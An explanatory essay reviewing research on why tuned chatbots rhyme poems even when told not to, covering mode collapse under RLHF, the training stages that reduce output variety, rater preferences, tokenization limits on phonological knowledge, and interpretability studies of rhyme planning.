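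The reward model scores one poem at a time. Giving a thousand users the same pleasant quatrains produces as much reward as giving them different good poems, so variety across conversations adds no reward. Only the penalty encourages variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward and treats the penalty as only resisting the collapse. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that a good but rare answer gets more reward. Slocum and colleagues attribute the collapse to the penalty, because a single number controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the starting model. The two accounts are more similar than they sound, because the formula depends on reward divided by β, so one can describe the same problem as too strong a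 reward or too weak a penalty.

Slocum and colleagues also help to explain why raising the temperature failed for janus. They tuned a model on preferences and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, and it often named the doctor Amelia. At temperature 1.4 the names varied more, but the stories filled up with non-words, and one broke off into computer code. Tuning had sharpened the probabilities of whole stories, whereas temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, even where only one choice makes sense.

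Fine-tuning on top-rated answers can have a similar effect without any reinforcement learning. Suppose raters give top marks to half of the rhymed poems and to 5% of the unrhymed ones. If 4% of the candidates rhyme, about 29% of the top-rated poems will. If a model that perfectly imitates those top-rated poems then writes the next batch of candidates, 81% of the new top-rated poems will rhyme, and after a third round 98% will. Text-davinci-002 may have narrowed in this way, though OpenAI disclosed too little about its training to confirm it.

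### Which stage of training costs variety

Most earlier comparisons of base and tuned models found that tuning reduces variety, but they traced the loss to different stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, list studies that trace the loss in reasoning tasks to supervised fine-tuning, the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, and the loss in stories to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, and is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF.

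Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3 to separate the effects of the training stages, because its developers released the model after each stage. Across 15 tasks, they had each version answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learned in its first stage from worked reasoning by only two other models. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix, and RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

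| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

*Changes in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.*

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine where the loss occurs. Their comparison is slightly flawed because the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think version, so its 38-point loss is a partial recovery from a 62-point loss. The small loss in RL-Zero also does not show that RLHF is harmless, because the reinforcement learning here had no KL penalty and rewarded results that software can check, such as correct maths answers, rather than people's taste in writing.

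On story prompts, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct versions. A language model judge still rated the finished versions' stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but won only about half of its comparisons. The Think version's score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Branwen had described this pattern in 2023, when he wrote that a count of words or tokens can miss the collapse entirely.

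None of this explains why a model would ignore a direct instruction. Dierking and colleagues tested this by training models to take one side in everyday decisions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF, though not every method on every model. With all three methods, the models usually took the trained side by default. With more training or a weaker penalty, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, even on topics left out of the training.

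The models had mostly stopped recognising which answer belonged to the other side. They rarely recognised it and still gave the trained answer. A little more training on recognition alone raised one model's ability to follow instructions from near zero to over 90% and left its default mostly unchanged. That fits Branwen's view of tuning as superficial and easy to undo, although the recognition questions closely resembled the test. The original training was also deliberately one-sided and used multiple-choice questions about values, so it shows that tuning can cause this kind of failure, but not that it did so in ChatGPT. GPT-4, at least, could tell that a rhyming poem was a bad answer to a request for an unrhymed one.

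Tuning can also make a model's answers more varied. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, for three of the models, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two human answers did. The fourth model started closest to the human level and at first moved further from it. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two of the models started with more varied solutions than human programmers and two with less varied ones, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level. The effect of supervised fine-tuning on variety therefore depends heavily on the examples.

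## Whether mode collapse explains the rhyming

Sharpening can turn rhyme into a rule only if something in the training already favours rhyme. Branwen proposed that this preference came from human raters. In his account, people using OpenAI's models, himself included, had asked for poems, and some of the results went to raters for comparison. Few raters were connoisseurs, and they preferred rhymed verse because anyone literate in English can judge it. The reward model learned this preference without learning what rhyme is, because byte-pair encoding hid the sounds of words, so it could reward only rhymes that the base model had memorised. Training then restricted the chatbot to that small set of rhymes.

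Branwen was more cautious in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, calling the cause "likely an interaction of BPEs with RLHF and/or rater biases". On this account, the raters may not have mattered. OpenAI has not published its comparisons of poems, so every test of the theory is indirect.

### The raters' taste

The best evidence on untrained taste comes from a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh. They showed non-expert readers poems by ten well-known poets alongside ChatGPT's imitations. The readers told them apart 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the imitations higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence in AI writing.

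That fits Branwen's picture of a rater who rewards easy verse, but Porter and Machery did not vary rhyme by itself, so readers who liked clear sentences could have given the same ratings. The readers in the study were also not checking whether a poem did what a user had asked.

*Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper on mode collapse, reports that when two answers were equally correct, raters tended to prefer the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability, which suggests a more general taste for familiar text. Whether this taste favours rhyme is less clear. Base models mostly leave modern verse unrhymed, so free verse is the more familiar kind of modern poetry. But a rhyme makes the last word of a line easier to predict, so a single rhymed poem could still count as more familiar than a single unrhymed one.

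Branwen at first thought it unlikely that OpenAI's contractors had told raters that all poems must rhyme, because contractors that incompetent would have caused more faults of the same kind. Branwen later suspected that raters had marked down all unrhymed poetry. If they did, the theory would change considerably, because raters with a mild preference for rhyme would weigh it against the user's instruction, whereas raters who think unrhymed poems are bad would mark them down even when the user asked for one.

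Rettberg, commenting on Heuser's study, also looks for an explanation in the people who judge the poems. On this reading, the rhyming reflects an idealised version of the reception the model learned about in fine-tuning more than the poems in its training data. The interpretation is reasonable, but Rettberg has no data from raters either, so the premise remains plausible but unconfirmed.

### Hidden sounds and safe rhymes

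Branwen's second premise is that the tokenizer makes it hard for a chatbot to identify rhymes. Trying something unusual therefore risks a bad rating, so training teaches the chatbot to return to verse where its memorised rhymes always work. A longer poem gives it more chances to do so. Branwen explained why ChatGPT repeated the same few jokes in the same way, since many jokes depend on puns.

Chatbots are bad at recognising rhyme. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.57 and 0.67 on English poems, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with a human expert. RhymeTagger scored 0.86, and two experts scored 0.88 when compared with each other. The chatbots missed rhymes with different spellings, such as "praise" and "days", and grouped words as rhymes when they only look somewhat alike, such as "she",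 "blue", "glide" and "alone".

These chatbots were listing rhymes in words, but a reward model computes a score from its internal state, which may hold more than a chatbot can report. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) measured this by training simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of several models to separate 200 rhyming pairs from 200 non-rhyming ones. No rhyming pair shared its last three letters. With ordinary tokens, probes on the best layer scored 66% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama 3.1, compared with 50% for guessing. Putting slashes between the letters, which forced the models to process each letter separately, raised the scores to 79% and 85%.

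So tokenization does weaken a model's grasp of rhyme, as Branwen thought, but models still learn a good deal about how words sound, and not only by memorising rhyming pairs. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a probe to predict a word's speech sounds from the numbers that represent it in a small Llama 3.2 model. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, against 42% when they replaced the model's numbers with random ones. When they shifted a word's representation from one vowel towards another, the model tended to offer rhymes with the new vowel. The ChatGPT of 2022 may have known less, as its six wrong explanations of one pun suggest. But later models that still rhyme against instructions seem to know more than memorised pairs.

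Processing text as single characters instead of tokens does not reliably bring a model's rhyming closer to that of human poets either. *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation* (Chen, Gröner and colleagues, 2024) compared the rhyme schemes of human quatrains with those produced by models trained on them. On average, character-level models matched the human mix of rhyme schemes better than token-based models in German and slightly worse in English. The comparison is rough because the character-level models were much smaller than the largest token-based ones.

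A deeper problem is that this premise explains well why a chatbot that rhymes would stick to familiar rhymes, but not why it rhymes when the user asks for an unrhymed poem. A chatbot should be able to use memorised pairs to avoid rhyme too. The theory requires the reward model to detect memorised rhymes well enough to reward them, so it should also detect them when they deserve a penalty. This makes it less likely that the reward model could not tell when a poem broke the instruction.

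### Planning the rhyme

Branwen also suspected that ChatGPT rhymed so well because it planned its line endings, and that tuned models did more of this planning than base models. Without planning, a model would end one line on any plausible word, look for a rhyme only at the end of the next, and often fail to find one.

A commenter suggested that the base and tuned models might look ahead equally far. The base model would assign a low probability to a rhyme it could anticipate, because most text continues differently, and tuning would make it follow that rhyme consistently. Branwen agreed that the two accounts would be hard to distinguish from a model's outputs and proposed the question to researchers who study models' internal workings.

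Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the researchers had expected to find none. After a line ending in "grab it", the concept "rabbit" became active inside the model before it started the next line, which then led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. They had no untuned Claude for comparison, so the result does not show that tuning caused the planning.

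Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, came much closer to the test Branwen wanted. They used 23 open models, including base and tuned versions, and altered each model's internal state at the end of a couplet's first line to suggest a different rhyme. In one case, this changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", altering the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In another test, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the models had written the second line to lead to that rhyme.

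Tuned models generally rhymed better and showed more planning than their base versions, as Branwen had guessed, but the base models planned too. Tuning seems to strengthen an existing tendency, which fits the commenter's account at least as well as Branwen's.

Other researchers have had trouble finding the plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested the tuned version of Gemma-2-2B on the "grab it" couplet. The model ended its line in "habit" but showed no sign of having chosen the word in advance. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), inserting a word at the line break of several open models never redirected the rhyme. In 1,540 of the 1,545 lines where the inserted word appeared, it was the first word. Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers looked for the plan, since the steering by Maar and colleagues worked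 on the last word of the first line in every model but on the line break in only some.

Planning explains skill at rhyming better than it explains the compulsion to rhyme. A model that can plan a line to end in "rabbit" can also plan one to end in "green", and Ladish got GPT-4 to do much the same with a list of line endings.

### From a preference to ignoring the user

The third premise is that optimisation turns the raters' preference for rhyme into near-certain rhyming. The formula for RLHF supports this, but it applies to each prompt separately. If raters marked down rhymed answers to "write a non-rhyming poem", the same training would push the rate of rhyming towards zero for that request while leaving it close to 100% for open requests. Branwen's theory therefore needs another premise, that training penalised poems too little for ignoring the instruction.

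The shortfall need not be large. Suppose again that 4% of the base model's poems rhyme, that rhyming adds 1 unit of reward, and that β is 0.1. If ignoring the instruction lowers the reward by half a unit, rhyming still raises the total reward, and about 86% of the tuned model's poems rhyme. If it lowers the reward by one and a half units, fewer than one in a thousand do.

Several things could have made the penalty too small. OpenAI may have collected few requests for unrhymed verse, so that the reward model applied what it had learned from open requests. Raters may have disliked unrhymed poems even when the user wanted one, as Branwen later suspected. The reward model may also have given too little weight to one word in the prompt. Branwen did not choose between these explanations in the original theory, and nobody outside OpenAI has the data to do so.

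### Too many rhymes in the training data

Heuser found little evidence that chatbots rhyme because they learn from so much rhymed verse, which could explain the rhyming without the raters. Heuser searched Dolma, the open dataset used to train OLMo2, for lines from known poems. For closed models, Heuser treated a model's ability to complete a poem from memory as a sign that the poem had been in its training data. The poems found in the data rhymed about as often as those not found. The largest excess of rhyme was negligible (a Cohen's d of 0.14), and the poems that closed models had memorised rhymed less often than the rest.

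This rules out less than Heuser suggests. It shows that rhymed poems were no more likely than unrhymed ones to get into the data, but if most of the poems in a collection rhyme, most of those in the data will too. The search was also limited to literary collections and canonical poems, so it left out song lyrics, greeting cards and most of the amateur verse that Gunderson had in mind.

Heuser's comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 is much stronger evidence. Both versions learned from the same original data, but only one went through instruction tuning, so the shared data cannot explain a difference between them. When they continued poems by postwar poets, the tuned version rhymed about 60% of the time and the base version about 10%, while the poets themselves rhymed 4% of the time. The tuned version also rhymed more than the base version after openings from every earlier period.

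Some of the gap may reflect skill, since base models are worse at rhyming and some of their attempts may have failed. The comparison also covers only one pair of models. Still, a sixfold difference is hard to explain by failed attempts, especially when the base model's rate is so close to the poets' rate.

Chen and colleagues trained general language models, without chat tuning, on human quatrains, more than 85% of which contained some rhyme. The poems had no labels for rhyme or metre. Every model except LLaMA3 wrote too many quatrains with no rhyme at all, so training on mostly rhymed verse does not by itself make a model rhyme compulsively. Weaker models probably had trouble rhyming even when the training called for it, though, so their unrhymed quatrains may reflect a lack of skill more than a lack of preference for rhyme.

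Rhymed training data may still contribute indirectly. A model learns from it that rhyme is one feature people expect of a poem, and tuning can then favour rhyme over the other features.

### Trouble with "not"

The commenter who disputed Branwen's genie example suggested that the word "poem" might outweigh "non-rhyming" inside the model. The reply to Ladish that recommended asking for "free verse" supports this a little, but the pizza poem counts against it.

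Heuser's completions are better evidence against this explanation, because they tend to rhyme even when there is no "not" to misread. Heuser also describes the differences between individual prompts as idiosyncratic, whereas a general weakness with negation should have made "free verse" prompts consistently easier to follow than "does NOT rhyme" prompts.

Poor handling of instructions could still determine whether a model keeps rhyming despite this tendency. The tuned Llama drifted strongly towards rhyme in its postwar completions, but an instruction usually overcame this. In Branwen's first year of tests on ChatGPT, the instruction almost never did. Nobody appears to have compared base and tuned versions of the same model on matched requests with and without a negation, which would show how much of the failure comes from mode collapse and how much from poor handling of instructions.

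### RLHF or tuning in general

Heuser describes the tuned Llama 3.1 as a product of RLHF, but Meta's recipe combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO and other steps. The comparison is therefore evidence that tuning as a whole produces the rhyming habit. Supervised fine-tuning could produce it without any reward model if most of the example poems rhymed, because the model would learn to rhyme when asked for a poem.

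Branwen's experience is weak evidence that RLHF caused the rhyming. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned without RLHF, rhymed a little and unconvincingly, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT rhymed fluently. Branwen found this "especially interesting" if the models had been trained differently. But OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time, and a model can rhyme well without rhyming compulsively. Branwen also got plenty of bland, unrhymed Japanese-style verse from text-davinci-003.

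### Claude and Gemini

According to Branwen's theory, Claude's training should have left its base model's range of poetry intact. Anthropic trained Claude partly on an AI's judgments of which answers better followed a set of written principles. Branwen thought that the texts used for this would seldom include poems and that the principles would be neutral about poetry. One user had already reported that Claude did not have ChatGPT's problem, or had only a much subtler form of it.

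Heuser's results go against this, since Claude did worse than ChatGPT both when the prompt called for unrhymed verse and when continuing postwar poems. Heuser tested later models than the Claude that Branwen was discussing, so the early reports may still have been accurate. Anthropic's published method used human ratings for helpfulness alongside the AI's judgments, so Branwen's theory could still hold if those raters liked rhyme too. Otherwise, either the AI's judgments favour rhyme or the cause lies in some other part of the tuning.

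When Bard seemed to write unrhymed poems reliably, Branwen wondered whether Google used a different tokenizer or had avoided whatever went wrong with OpenAI's ratings. But Gemini Pro did worst of all the models when Heuser prompted them for unrhymed verse. Bard may have run a different version of Gemini, and Branwen had said only that it "may" have solved the problem. Still, Google had not solved it for all its models.
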